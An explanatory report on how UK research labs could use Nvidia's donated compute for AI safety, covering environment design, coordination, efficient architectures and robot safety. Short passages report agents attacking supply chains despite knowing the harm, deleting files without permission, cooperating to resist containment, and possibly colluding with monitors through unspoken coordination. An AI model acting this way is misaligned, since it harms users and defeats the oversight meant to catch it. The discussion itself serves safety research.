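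Foerster's group returned to the theory in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025). Earlier guarantees described the student that would emerge if training converged, but did not show that it would converge. The paper gives an algorithm that provably converges, under stated assumptions, when the teacher gains exactly what the student loses. In experiments, the algorithm outperformed earlier methods in several environments of varying difficulty. This is useful progress on robustness, but simulated worlds with clear rewards are very different from the conditions an agent would face with access to someone's email.

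### Working with unfamiliar partners

FLAIR also studies cooperation. Two agents that train together can develop habits that work only with each other, and then fail with a new partner. Zero-shot coordination is the ability to cooperate with a new partner on the first attempt, without prior agreement.

Foerster and three colleagues illustrated the difficulty in 2020 with a ten-lever game. Two players each pull one lever and get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together will settle on one of the nine, since these give more points. Two agents from different training runs then have a one-in-nine chance of matching and earn 0.11 points on average. They would do much better by both choosing the tenth lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

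Cooperation with people is harder to test because human trials are slow, expensive and difficult to repeat. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), also from Foerster's group, addresses this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. To do well, they have to work out why a partner gave a particular hint.

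The researchers trained artificial players on a large collection of human games and used them as stand-ins for people. They released only 3,079 games to other teams (1,858 for two players and 1,221 for three) to encourage methods that need little human data. They also kept the artificial players on their own system, so other teams could test against them but not train on them. In the two-player game, the best method the researchers tried used no human games, which suggests that existing methods made poor use of the small sample.

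The design makes results easy to reproduce, and hosting the artificial players is a sensible way to prevent tuning an agent to the test. But these players only imitate people who chose to play Hanabi online. An agent that does well with them would still need testing with real people, including beginners.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), which Foerster co-wrote, studies zero-shot coordination in agents built on large language models. *CooperBench* (January 2026), by a different group, shows why coordination matters. In its tests, coding agents that worked together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload.

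Better cooperation can make AI agents less safe. Cooperation between the OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July made their misbehaviour harder to contain. Many safeguards also rely on one model to monitor another. If two models can coordinate without communicating, as the players do when they both pick the tenth lever, a monitor might help the agent it is supposed to check. Research on zero-shot coordination could measure how likely that is, and BOLD's researchers are well suited to do this work.

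### Finding rare failures

Automatic environment design could make tests of unwanted behaviour more efficient. AISI's supply-chain evaluation used a fixed set of scenarios, and GPT-6 Astra misbehaved far more often in ten of them than in the rest. An automatic generator could start from those ten, vary the instructions, tools or earlier failures in each, and keep the versions that reveal most about what triggers an attack.

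This could save many test runs. Suppose that one office task in 1,000 can lead an agent to delete files without permission, and that the agent does so in half of its runs on such tasks. A tester who picks tasks at random would need 2,000 runs on average to see the first deletion. If a generator made these tasks 100 times as common, the average would fall to 20 runs, although finding the tasks would also use some compute.

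In this example, the agent deletes files in 5% of the generated tasks but only 0.05% of ordinary ones, so the tester would still need a sample of ordinary tasks to estimate how often the failure happens in use.

Scoring tasks by learnability would pick out the dangerous office tasks, because the agent behaves well in about half of its attempts at them. But it would miss a failure that is rare in every task. If the agent behaves well in 99.9% of its attempts at a task, learnability is 0.001, about 1/250 of the maximum, so the software would discard the task as mastered.

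Regret can account for the severity of a failure. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task and loses 1,000 if it destroys a customer's data, which it does once in 1,000 attempts. Its average return is close to zero, while a perfect agent would earn 1, so the regret is about 1. A harmless task that the agent completes half the time, earning nothing when it fails, has a regret of only 0.5. The dangerous task therefore gets priority, as long as the penalty for the damage is sensible and the agent makes enough attempts for the failure to show up. A safety project should probably use a score like this rather than learnability alone.

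Safety testers could also adopt the robustness test in *No Regrets*, which generates a large number of tasks and reports how the agent does on its worst ones instead of averaging over all of them. Those tasks need fresh runs, since the agent will have done badly on some by chance.

### Training agents for unfamiliar situations

Recent studies from outside BOLD suggest that agents need more varied training. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a sandbox in which they could separately change the user's requests, the available tools, the information returned and the subject of the task. Agents trained by imitating examples and agents trained by reinforcement both performed worse when conditions changed, though by varying amounts. To address this, the researchers proposed adding disturbances to the examples during training.

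*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tests whether agents that work through a computer's command line remain reliable when the surrounding software changes, much as engineers test a system's resilience by breaking parts of it. Most earlier tests used types of change that researchers had chosen in advance. An automatic generator could look for changes that nobody had thought to include.

This could prevent some accidents. An agent that has learned to delete temporary files in one folder might be used on a computer where that folder contains the only copy of someone's work. If its training had included many file layouts and a penalty for deleting anything valuable, it might have learned to check first. Without the penalty, the same variety might only have taught it to delete files on more kinds of computer.

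### Why better training can also raise capability

Methods that choose useful training tasks improve whatever ability the reward measures. *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) describes a language model that helps to design its own training. After each stage, the model receives a summary of its behaviour and failures and proposes settings for the next set of environments. The experiments use small grids that several agents must navigate, because researchers can control these environments closely. The paper's stated motivation is that the design of an environment strongly affects how well a model generalises and what new capabilities it develops.

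An agent that copes well with the unexpected may also be more dangerous. In AISI's October study, some models held back from an attack mainly because of practical obstacles. Training such agents to get around obstacles without also teaching them which limits to respect could make attacks more common. Some training tasks should therefore make stopping to ask the right response to a blocked request.

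Researchers can check for this by measuring harmful behaviour as well as success. A robustness paper that reports only a higher completion rate shows that the agent became more capable, but not whether it became safer. The same new situations should include harmful tasks and tasks the agent isn't permitted to finish. Foerster's emphasis on open publication would help because outsiders could rerun the tests. However, somebody could also take a published environment meant for training a cautious agent and change the reward to train a reckless one.

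### BOLD and the donated compute

By early December 2026, BOLD had published no project that used compute from Nvidia's pledge, and nobody had reported an award to BOLD. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, from November, lists a UKRI grant, a fellowship from the Cooperative AI Foundation and several scholarships as its funding, but not Nvidia. Nvidia supported BOLD's teams before October, so an acknowledgement of the company in a future paper would not be enough to show that the pledge had supported the work.

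Automatic environment design for language-model agents would be a good use of the donation. Radar Digital reported that the programme covers testing threats in controlled environments and developing reproducible evaluation measures, and a BOLD project could supply both. Simulating mazes takes little compute, but suppose that each attempt by a language-model agent takes one GPU-hour. Scoring 1,000 tasks with ten attempts each would use 10,000 GPU-hours, the whole of a Gateway award on the AI Research Resource. A study with 100 such rounds would need a million GPU-hours, not counting training, which would be worth $3 million at $3 an hour. That is 6% of Nvidia's annual contribution, and BOLD could hardly pay for it from an initial grant of £8 million.

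## SOFAIR: new open AI architectures led by UCL

The Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR) aims to design AI models that people can download and run without a data centre. UCL leads the lab, with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh as partners. SOFAIR shares up to £60 million of public funding with BOLD, which mainly studies how AI learns, and focuses more than BOLD does on architecture, the arrangement of calculations that turns a model's input into its output.

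### People and aims

David Barber directs both SOFAIR and UCL's Centre for Artificial Intelligence. Gen AI Hub's *Why academic AI research is essential* gives Barber's field as probabilistic modelling and reasoning, which deals with how confident a system should be in its conclusions. Niven reported in *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible* that Barber has run the Gen AI Hub, a publicly funded research network, since before SOFAIR existed, and that many of the hub's members are joining the new laboratory.

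The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI* names Yarin Gal, Mark van der Wilk, Michael Bronstein and Michael Wooldridge among the partners. The laboratory draws on computer science, mathematics and statistics, as well as neuroscience, because some of the planned designs borrow from how the brain combines different kinds of thinking.

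In the statement UKRI published in June 2026, Barber complained that many current AI systems still give inaccurate answers and that most have similar architectures. Their users also depend on a few suppliers. SOFAIR plans to release open-source models for widely available hardware, which could include ordinary consumer computers, according to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*.

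The most concrete account of the research is a University of Edinburgh job advertisement, *Post-Doctoral Research Associates (PDRAs)* (2026). It offers five SOFAIR posts under Frank Keller, Mirella Lapata, Amos Storkey and Ivan Titov. The researchers will work on models made of separate modules, models that adjust how much computation they use, and training methods that don't use gradients, the calculations backpropagation relies on. The work on training methods overlaps with BOLD's research. The stated goals are better reasoning, efficiency and interpretability (how well people can understand what happens inside a model).

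### Why long texts are expensive

Almost all large language models use an architecture called the transformer. It divides text into tokens and calculates three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. The query describes the information to look for, the key acts as a label, and the value holds the content. In full attention, the transformer compares each token's query with every token's key, and the values with the best-matching keys contribute most to the result.

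A text of 1,000 tokens therefore needs about a million comparisons. A text 100 times longer needs 10 billion, or 10,000 times as many. Models that write text compare each token only with earlier ones, which roughly halves both figures but leaves the ratio the same. The rest of the model's computation grows in proportion to the text's length, so attention makes up most of the total only when texts are long.

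Agents accumulate long texts as they work, and a transformer has to keep the keys and values for every token. If these take up 128 kilobytes per token, 100,000 tokens would fill 13 gigabytes, more than many home graphics cards hold, before counting the model itself.

### A memory of fixed size

Linear attention is an alternative that carries a running summary forward. For each token, the model multiplies the value by the key and adds the result to a memory that never grows:

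new memory = old memory + value × key

Linear attention looks something up by multiplying the memory by a query. Each new token takes the same amount of computation however much text came before, so a text 100 times longer takes about 100 times the computation. The drawback is that items in memory interfere with each other, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose each key is a pair of numbers and each value is a single number. The model stores 5 under the key (1, 0), 3 under (0, 1) and 10 under (0.6, 0.8). The memory is the sum of the three products:

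(5, 0) + (0, 3) + (6, 8) = (11, 11)

Looking up the first item means multiplying the memory by (1, 0) and adding the results, which gives 11 instead of 5. A memory of two numbers can hold only two separate items, so adding the third means neither of the first two can be looked up correctly.

Newer designs reduce the damage by correcting errors as they write to memory. Before storing the third item, the model calculates that its memory already returns 5.4 for that key. It then adds only enough to make up the difference of 4.6, leaving a memory of about (7.8, 6.7).

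| Item | Correct value | Value returned after simple addition | Value returned after error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 11 | 7.8 |
| Second | 3 | 11 | 6.7 |
| Third | 10 | 15.4 | 10 |

The memory now returns the newest item correctly and the older ones with less error, but it still has room for only two items. Some designs also fade old information or erase particular items. Real models have far larger memories than this example, but any memory of fixed size eventually fills up. Full attention stores every item separately, which is why it retrieves details so well and needs so much memory and computation.

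SOFAIR was still hiring in September 2026, so evidence on how well such designs work must come from elsewhere for now. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, studied associative recall, the ability to retrieve an item linked to another earlier in the text. Linear models were disproportionately worse at it than models with full attention. In artificial tasks, the number of items a model could recall depended on its memory size in a similar way across all the linear designs tested.

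Memory size was only part of the explanation. Ordinary training did not reliably teach a linear model to copy from earlier text, although a comparable model with full attention learned to do so. Lindqvist and Orvieto then tried two changes to the training, keeping the architecture, amount of text and number of training steps the same. Both improved recall and narrowed the gap over long distances, but general language ability suffered slightly.

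This is encouraging for SOFAIR because it suggests that existing linear designs can do more than normal training brings out. It also makes architectures harder to compare, because a researcher who trains two designs in the same way may conclude that one is worse when it only needed different training.

Poor recall could be dangerous in an agent. If a user forbids changes to one folder at the start of a long task, an agent that loses the folder's name may later delete the folder's contents. To protect such details, a designer can use full attention in some of a model's layers and linear attention in the others. With full attention in one layer out of four, the model makes a quarter as many comparisons as it would with full attention in every layer, though the number still grows with the square of the text's length.

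Modular designs, which Edinburgh plans to study, save computation in another way. A model with 20 billion parameters in ten equal modules that uses two modules for each token needs roughly as much computation per token as a 4-billion-parameter model. But the computer still has to store all ten modules, which take up 40 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Several ordinary machines could share the modules, but the connection between the machines might then limit the speed. The Edinburgh advertisement mentions both distributed and small-memory hardware, so the researchers will have to deal with this trade-off.

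### Why cheaper models take so much compute to develop

Finding a design that runs on little compute can itself take a lot of compute. Researchers have to train each candidate, and they need to compare the candidates at several sizes because an advantage in a small model may disappear in a larger one.

The table shows the estimated GPU time for one training run at each model size. The estimates assume 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, and the same GPU speed and number of calculations per parameter as the estimates for *Deep Ignorance*.

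| Parameters | Training tokens | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 83 | $250 |
| 3 billion | 60 billion | 750 | $2,250 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 8,300 | $25,000 |
| 30 billion | 600 billion | 75,000 | $225,000 |

A model with ten times the parameters takes 100 times the compute to train, because it also trains on ten times the text. Suppose SOFAIR compares a transformer with nine alternatives at the three smaller sizes. Suppose it also tries three training methods for each design, since Lindqvist and Orvieto found that training matters, and does every run three times to allow for chance. That would take about 825,000 GPU-hours. Training the best three designs once at 30 billion parameters would add 225,000, for a total of 1.05 million GPU-hours, or about $3.2 million.

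SOFAIR already has public compute. *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, UKRI's original call for proposals, guaranteed the winner 2 million GPU-hours a year on the AI Research Resource. UKRI was then planning one laboratory, and it is unclear whether SOFAIR and BOLD each get that amount or share it. The government later valued the two laboratories' computing access at "tens of millions of pounds". Over six years at $3 per GPU-hour, a shared allocation would be worth about £27 million and two full ones about £55 million, so the government's valuation is consistent with both.

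The comparison above would therefore use between half and all of SOFAIR's public compute for a year. If SOFAIR received the same guessed share of Nvidia's donation as BOLD, it would gain about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, at least doubling what it has.

Even that would leave it far from the largest models. Oxford says SOFAIR is developing an open-source "frontier" model that handles more than text, as a testbed. A single full-scale training run of 4.4 million GPU-hours would use more than a year's worth of the public and donated compute combined. SOFAIR will probably have to build a much smaller model, which would still be useful for testing designs.

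### Whether SOFAIR and BOLD do safety research

UKRI founded the two laboratories for a broader purpose than the agent safety research in Nvidia's pledge. In its call for applications, UKRI set no research priorities beyond novel, fundamental AI development. The call's aims included attracting investment and securing Britain's stake in the next generation of AI. Applicants had to consider security, ethics and the unintended effects of their work, but they could do so without studying safety.

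BOLD's recruitment is similarly broad. ELLIS's *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026) promises fellows "full academic freedom" and "serious compute". Fellows hired on those terms may have no interest in agent safety, and BOLD could hardly require them to work on it, but it could reserve the Nvidia hours for those who choose to.

Most of the work at SOFAIR and BOLD is general AI research, judging by their founding aims. The argument for giving them safety compute anyway is that many accidents begin with an unreliable model. Lapata told the University of Edinburgh that SOFAIR would study which architectures, data and learning principles could make AI "more reliable, more transparent". Oxford also mentions better awareness of uncertainty.

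Agents can decide more safely when to act without asking if they estimate their uncertainty accurately. Suppose an agent may delete a file without asking only if it is at least 99% sure that the deletion is right. If its estimates are accurate, at most one in 100 of these deletions will be a mistake. If it is right only 90% of the time when it reports 99%, ten in 100 will be.

But an agent can know that an action is harmful and take it anyway. Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that its attack would harm real people, yet it carried on, so more accurate answers would not have stopped it. Reliability prevents mistakes, but much of what worries safety researchers does not come from an agent getting something wrong.

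New architectures could make models easier to study. If a module has one identifiable job, researchers can switch it off and see what changes, which is difficult when every ability is spread across the whole model. But new architectures could also make it harder to monitor a model through its chain of thought. Edinburgh's researchers want to go beyond next-token prediction, which current models use to learn and generate text. If one of their designs reasoned mostly in internal numbers, it might work better but leave a monitor little to read. Interpretability is one of SOFAIR's stated goals, so its researchers have good reason to measure how easily each new design can be monitored.

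More varied architectures might also help, because a monitor with a different architecture might catch attacks that monitors built on the same model all miss. It's unclear how much this would help, since models also pick up shared faults from similar training data. SOFAIR could find out by training several designs on identical data and counting the attacks that all of them miss. This would clearly be a safety project, and few other groups will have the models to do it.

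One argument against SOFAIR is that its success could make AI more dangerous. Criminals could run a capable open model on a home computer, and a cheaper model is also cheaper to retrain. Efficient designs also help the largest companies. A tenfold saving that lets a university do the work of 1,000 GPUs with 100 would also let a company with 100,000 GPUs do the work of a million. If AI is already advancing faster than people can make it safe, such a saving could widen the gap.

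The danger from the models looks small for now. Capable open-weight models such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro already exist, and a university model trained on a few million GPU-hours is unlikely to give a criminal much that they lack. The effect on the pace of AI development is a bigger concern, because a good architecture would spread to every developer. SOFAIR may make less difference to that pace because large companies are also searching for efficient designs, although they may not share what they find. Public funding already pays for SOFAIR's research, so using compute promised for safety to speed it up would need a better reason than the claim that more reliable AI is safer.

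### Conditions that would settle the matter

Fundamental research can qualify as safety research if it is aimed at a safety problem. UCL's *Research Fellow* advertises a post in deep-learning theory, studying how the number of layers in a network affects what it learns. The project uses this theory to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely, and whether safety training works. OpenAI's Alignment Team funded the grant, which AISI awarded. The theory would fit in SOFAIR, but the post's description specifies the safety problems it is meant to help solve.

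In project descriptions for the donated compute, researchers could follow that example by naming the unwanted behaviour or safeguard they will study, explaining how they will measure it, and estimating the GPU-hours. A project belongs on the public compute if its researchers would consider it a success to make the model more accurate without changing its harmful behaviour.

Under this test, a study of whether linear-attention agents forget their permissions during long tasks would qualify, but a comparison of architectures on general knowledge would not. Training SOFAIR's testbed is borderline, since safety researchers might use it heavily or hardly at all. The laboratory could use its public allocation for the training and Nvidia's for safety experiments on the finished model.

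The conditions of use can be simple. Nvidia or an independent panel could list the subjects and kinds of research it allows, as the government does in its *AI open access call*. For any project that produces a capable open model, the panel should also require tests of what the model can do after retraining, with results available before the weights are released.

The call already requires updates to UKRI every six months, annual reports, and an independent advisory board that meets quarterly, so SOFAIR could list its Nvidia-funded projects and their GPU-hours in the same reports with little extra work. It should list them separately from its other work. UKRI also expects partners to contribute cash or resources to the laboratory, so the same GPU-hours could otherwise count as support for fundamental AI in one document and as agent safety research in another.

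A laboratory could still follow every rule and move its existing safety projects onto the donated chips, freeing public compute for general research. It could free only as much compute as those projects had been using. If SOFAIR had been using 200,000 GPU-hours a year for safety research and received 2.2 million more for that purpose alone, it could free at most 200,000 for other work. The remaining 2 million would have to go to new safety research or stay unused. To check whether SOFAIR had moved projects this way, a reviewer would need to know how many GPU-hours it used for safety research before the first donated chips became available, so the laboratory should record that figure now.

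## Imperial College London: safety engineering and robotics

Under the pledge, Imperial will work partly on safety engineering and robotics, according to Radar Digital. The News International used the narrower term "robotics safety", which excludes robotics research unrelated to safety. The college had not named any projects or departments when Carrillo wrote about the pledge in *Felix*, the student newspaper, on 22 October 2026, and no details had become public by early December.

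Imperial already does research in both fields. Antoine Cully's group studies robots that adapt to damage, and Alessio Lomuscio's group works on proving limits on what a neural network can output. Neither group is a confirmed recipient of the compute. Cully also leads Imperial's team in BOLD, as Ntumba reported, so the robot research might qualify for BOLD's share, Imperial's share, or both.

### Safety engineering for a robot arm

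Safety engineers in factories, railways and aviation follow a sequence that is much older than modern AI. They identify the hazards, estimate the risk from each, set limits that reduce it, and collect evidence that the limits hold. They could apply the same steps to a laboratory where a robot arm hands samples to people. An AI agent reads requests and decides what the arm should do next, and an ordinary controller moves the joints.

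The engineers begin by listing the ways the arm could hurt someone, such as hitting a person's hand, pinning someone against a bench or dropping a glass vial. These accidents have more possible causes when an agent controls the arm instead of a fixed program. The agent might misunderstand a request, follow an instruction that someone has hidden in a document, or treat the emergency stop as an obstacle to finishing its task.

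Next they estimate how often each accident would happen and how serious it would be. Suppose the arm makes 2,000 movements a day, and a person is within reach during 100 of them. If the agent chooses a wrong movement once in 1,000 times, and one in ten of those would hit the person, the arm will hit somebody about once every 100 days. The harm depends heavily on speed, because a moving object's energy grows with the square of its speed. An arm with 10 kilograms of moving mass carries 5 joules at 1 metre per second, but only 0.3 joules at a quarter of that speed.

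The limits have to hold whatever the agent decides, so a separate safety controller should enforce them. One such limit is the distance at which the arm must begin to stop:

stopping distance = distance the person covers + distance the arm covers

Suppose the sensor takes 0.1 seconds to detect someone, and an arm moving at 1 metre per second takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres and the arm covers 0.25, so the arm needs 0.89 metres of separation to stop in time. If the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second, with the same braking, 0.31 metres is enough. The arm can then hold still while the person takes the sample.

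The engineers collect evidence by timing the real arm as it stops with its heaviest load and with worn brakes. They also unplug the sensor to check that the arm stops without it, and deliberately send bad commands. If the stop works 999 times in 1,000, collisions should fall from one in 100 days to one in 100,000 days. That calculation assumes that the stop and the agent fail independently. If both rely on the same camera, a dirty lens could mislead the agent and hide the person from the safety controller at the same time, and collisions would be much more common than calculated.

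When the laboratory replaces the agent's model with a newer one, the evidence about a separate stop remains valid because the stop doesn't depend on the model. The engineers only have to revise the list of hazards and the estimate of the agent's error rate. But the stop protects people only from the arm's movement, and would not prevent the agent from handing someone the wrong chemical.

### How quality-diversity methods work

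Cully's group specialises in quality-diversity methods, which build a collection of different behaviours and improve each one, whereas most training methods look for a single best behaviour. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) explains that MAP-Elites, a well-known example, keeps its collection in a grid.

Suppose researchers want a four-legged robot to learn many ways of walking. They could describe each gait by how much of the time the left feet touch the ground and how much of the time the right feet do. Dividing each measure into ten levels gives a grid of 100 cells. The software takes a stored gait, changes it slightly at random and tests the new version in simulation to find its cell and its speed. If that cell is empty or holds a slower gait, the software stores the new gait there. Otherwise, it discards the new gait.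 It then repeats the cycle.

A gait competes only with others in its own cell, so a slow limp that keeps one side's feet mostly off the ground stays in the collection even if gaits in other cells are three times as fast. The limp is useless to an intact robot but may be the best option for one with a broken leg.

Cully and three colleagues demonstrated this with a six-legged robot in a 2015 paper in *Nature*, when Cully worked in Paris. They described each gait by the share of time each leg touched the ground. Five levels per leg gave 15,625 cells, and the software filled about 13,000 of them using a simulation of the undamaged robot. The researchers then damaged the real robot in five ways, including removing a leg.

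The damaged robot first tried the gait that the simulation had predicted would be fastest. If that gait performed worse than predicted, the software lowered its predictions for similar gaits and chose the next most promising one. The robot took less than two minutes to find a gait that worked, without needing to identify the broken part.

### Learning without a simulator

URSA, a newer method from Cully's group, needs neither the simulator nor the hand-designed grid. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) used it to train a four-legged Unitree A1 robot in the real world. While the robot gathered five hours of data, a single GPU trained a model to predict the results of its movements. The robot's control network was trained on those predictions, so it needed much less time on the real robot.

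URSA keeps a fixed-size collection of 4,096 behaviours, which the researchers call skills. Each time the robot records a new one, the software removes whichever skill is closest to another, so the collection becomes more varied without growing. The software also learns its own way of describing skills by compressing the robot's joint angles and body height into two numbers. In simulation, the resulting gaits covered four times as wide a range of joint positions as those from two comparison methods.

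The researchers then disabled joints and whole legs. URSA beat both comparison methods in five of nine kinds of damage in simulation and three of five on the real robot, though the real-robot results are weak evidence because they are medians of only two runs. When a whole leg failed in simulation, one of the comparison methods did better than URSA with only eight gaits, all of them close to the best the robot could do. A robot that learns many different skills gets less practice at each one.

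For some of the simulated results, the researchers ran every skill and reported the best. A damaged robot could not do that in practice, because trying 4,096 skills for 12.5 seconds each (the time the robot spent on a skill in training) would take 14 hours. Grillotti and colleagues therefore also tested URSA with the search method from 2015, which needs only a few trials. With that search, URSA still beat both comparison methods when an upper-leg joint was damaged.

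URSA includes a safety limit to protect the robot. The researchers defined safe states as those in which the robot stays upright. The limit applies to an expected total over time, so it can allow an occasional fall. For a robot that works near people, the definition of a safe state would have to include distance, speed and force, and the robot would still need a separate stop.

### Proving limits on a neural network

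Neural network verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated range, while a test covers only the situations that someone tries. Lomuscio's group published two verification programs in 2020, Venus and VeriNet.

A very small network shows how such a proof works. Suppose it sets the speed of the laboratory arm from *x*, the distance in metres to the nearest person. It has two hidden units, *a* and *b*, neither of which can go below zero:

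a = max(0, x − 0.2)

b = max(0, x − 0.6)

speed = a − b

The engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 0.5 metres per second when the person is between 0.2 and 1 metre away. Over that range, *a* lies between 0 and 0.8, and *b* between 0 and 0.4. The simplest method combines the largest *a* with the smallest *b* and gives an upper bound of 0.8. This bound is too high to prove the limit, but it doesn't show that the network is unsafe, because *a* reaches 0.8 only at 1 metre, where *b* is 0.4 rather than 0.

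Splitting the range at 0.6 metres gives the exact answer. Below that point *b* is zero, so the speed is x − 0.2, which is at most 0.4. Above it the speed is (x − 0.2) − (x − 0.6), which is always 0.4. The arm therefore never exceeds 0.4 metres per second in the range, even at distances nobody has tested.

Larger networks are much harder to verify because each unit whose output could be either zero or positive can double the number of pieces to check. Fifty such units could produce more than 10¹⁵ pieces. Venus reduces the number by ruling out combinations that can never occur. GPUs can help by calculating bounds for many pieces at once.

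The proof covers only the number the network receives. If the sensor reports 0.8 metres when the person is 0.1 metres away, the arm will move at 0.4 metres per second and the proof will still be correct. Verification also suits the small network that sets the arm's speed far better than the language model that directs the arm. A language model has billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to write "do what the scientist meant" as a range of numbers.

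### Where GPUs would help

One run of URSA on the real robot used about five GPU-hours, so repeating it would use very little of the donated compute. A search for dangerous situations could use far more. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* reports that researchers have already used quality-diversity methods to look for failures when people work with robot arms. For the laboratory arm, such a search could use a grid with the speed of the person's hand on one axis and the moment the person reaches in on the other. Each cell would keep the nearest miss found so far. The engineers would then see many kinds of danger, whereas an ordinary search for the worst case might return hundreds of versions of the same accident.

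Suppose the grid has 2,500 cells and the search averages 1,000 ten-second trials per cell. One real arm running without a break would take 289 days to complete the 2.5 million trials. A GPU simulating 4,000 arms at once, each at normal speed, would finish in under two hours.

The agent would cost much more to run than the simulated arm. If its language model used one GPU-minute in each trial, the search would take about 42,000 GPU-hours, or $125,000 at $3 an hour. That is more than four times the largest Gateway award on the AI Research Resource, but only 0.25% of what Nvidia's annual contribution would buy. The engineers could avoid most of this computation by running the first search with simple scripted commands and using the language model only in the cells that looked dangerous, but they might miss dangers that arise only from the agent's decisions.

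A quick test can also reduce the computation needed. *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity* (2026) used MAP-Elites, which usually needs many trials, to design robot bodies. The software used a controller that quickly showed how well each body could move, which allowed it to find nearly 4,000 different designs in a single run.

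*UniLab* (2026) describes a system that simulates robots on CPUs and uses GPUs only for learning. Such a project would run slowly on a cloud machine with many GPUs and few CPUs, so Imperial should specify how many of each it needs when it asks for capacity. The arm's emergency stop should not run in the cloud, because a broken internet connection would disable it.

### The gap between simulation and reality

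A simulated arm differs from the real one in ways that its designers may not know about. Joints wear, cables pull on the arm, and sensors respond more slowly than the manufacturer promised. Suppose the simulated arm stops in 0.3 seconds but the real one, with worn brakes, takes 0.45. At 1 metre per second, the real arm must begin to stop when the person is 1.2 metres away instead of 0.89. Every trial in the simulation would contain the same error, so running more trials would not reveal that the distance was wrong.

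Engineers can reduce this risk by varying the brakes, friction and load between simulated trials, then choosing a limit that works across the whole range. This is a good use of extra GPUs, but it protects people only if the engineers have thought of everything that varies and the range includes the real values. Training on the real machine, as URSA does, avoids errors in a hand-built simulator, but no laboratory can let an arm learn about collisions by hitting people. People are also the hardest part of the scene to simulate, since someone who is startled may pull away or grab the arm.

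The final evidence therefore has to come from a real arm, with a force-measuring dummy in place of the person. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 handovers without a failure, or 50 hours at one minute each. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 handovers, or about seven months of continuous operation. A simulator could run that many in minutes, but the result would apply only to the simulated arm.

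Physical trials are slow, so the engineers should use many of them to test the situations that came closest to an accident in simulation. If the real arm stops later than the simulated one, they can correct the simulator and search again. Imperial would need other funding for the arm, the dummy and the technicians.

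## Government backing and reliance on company donations

Imperial would need money for a robot arm and technicians, and the government provides much of the funding for university research in Britain. Ministers welcomed Nvidia's pledge in October 2026 but announced no public funds to go with it.

### What the ministers said

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called the donation a vote of confidence in British AI research, especially on the safety of the most advanced models. In the statement carried by webindia123, Narayan said the compute would help British "innovators" get the resources they need and help build an AI future that is safe, secure and in people's interests. Narayan added that these aims would be central to Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Dina reported that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said the donation would help British researchers lead.

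"Innovators" usually means startups and inventors, but Nvidia promised the compute to safety and security researchers. The word suggests that ministers value the pledge as support for British industry as well as for safety, though it does not affect who can apply.

Neither minister announced a government role in the scheme. The coverage mentions no public money, no official on a selection panel and no duty on Nvidia to report to a department. Any of these could still be added, because Nvidia had signed no contracts when it made the pledge. On the public record, however, the government has only endorsed a private donation and has no evident way to make Nvidia keep its pledge.

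Ministers have some connection to the recipients through UKRI, which funds BOLD and SOFAIR with up to £60 million between them. UKRI's original call required the winning laboratory to report on its work, so the government could learn how the two laboratories use their share of the compute. It has no similar arrangement for the larger share, which is for the wider safety community.

### The defence measures announced at Imperial

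On 12 October, two days before Huang presented the pledge in London, Narayan gave a speech on AI risk at Base One, Imperial's incubator for science and technology companies. Narayan said a breach of Britain's cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable", as Carrillo (2026) reported in *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) sets out the measures. The government will extend two pilots in which advanced AI models helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. It will consider how operators of essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the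 emergencies governments usually plan for. The government also promised to support AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems.

Woollacott (2026) asked in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* whether the pledges go far enough. Most are at an early stage. The pilots have produced results, but the government is still exploring changes to the law and has not yet published details of its support for verification.

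None of the measures gives researchers compute, although some depend on research that needs it. A hospital can report a near miss only if somebody notices that its agent almost did something harmful, which would be difficult with a monitor that raises 50 false alarms for every real one. Researchers could use Nvidia's compute to develop better monitors.

Developers of open-source models get public compute through the AI Research Resource, which is open to academics as well as AI developers. SOFAIR, which plans to release its models, also has an allocation there.

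### Leading in evaluation without a major developer

Britain has no major AI developer of its own. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. The government has instead tried to make Britain a leader in testing other countries' models and managing their risks. According to *Nvidia donerer regnekraft til KI-forskning i Storbritannia* (Meese, 2026), a Norwegian report that draws on Reuters, Nvidia's pledge strengthens Britain's ambition to become a global centre for AI governance and safety.

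The strategy makes sense for a medium-sized country. Testing a model takes skilled people, access to the model and a moderate amount of compute, but costs far less than training a leading model. Developers get expert testing from an organisation that does not sell a rival product. Britain gets early warning of what new models can do and more influence when governments negotiate standards.

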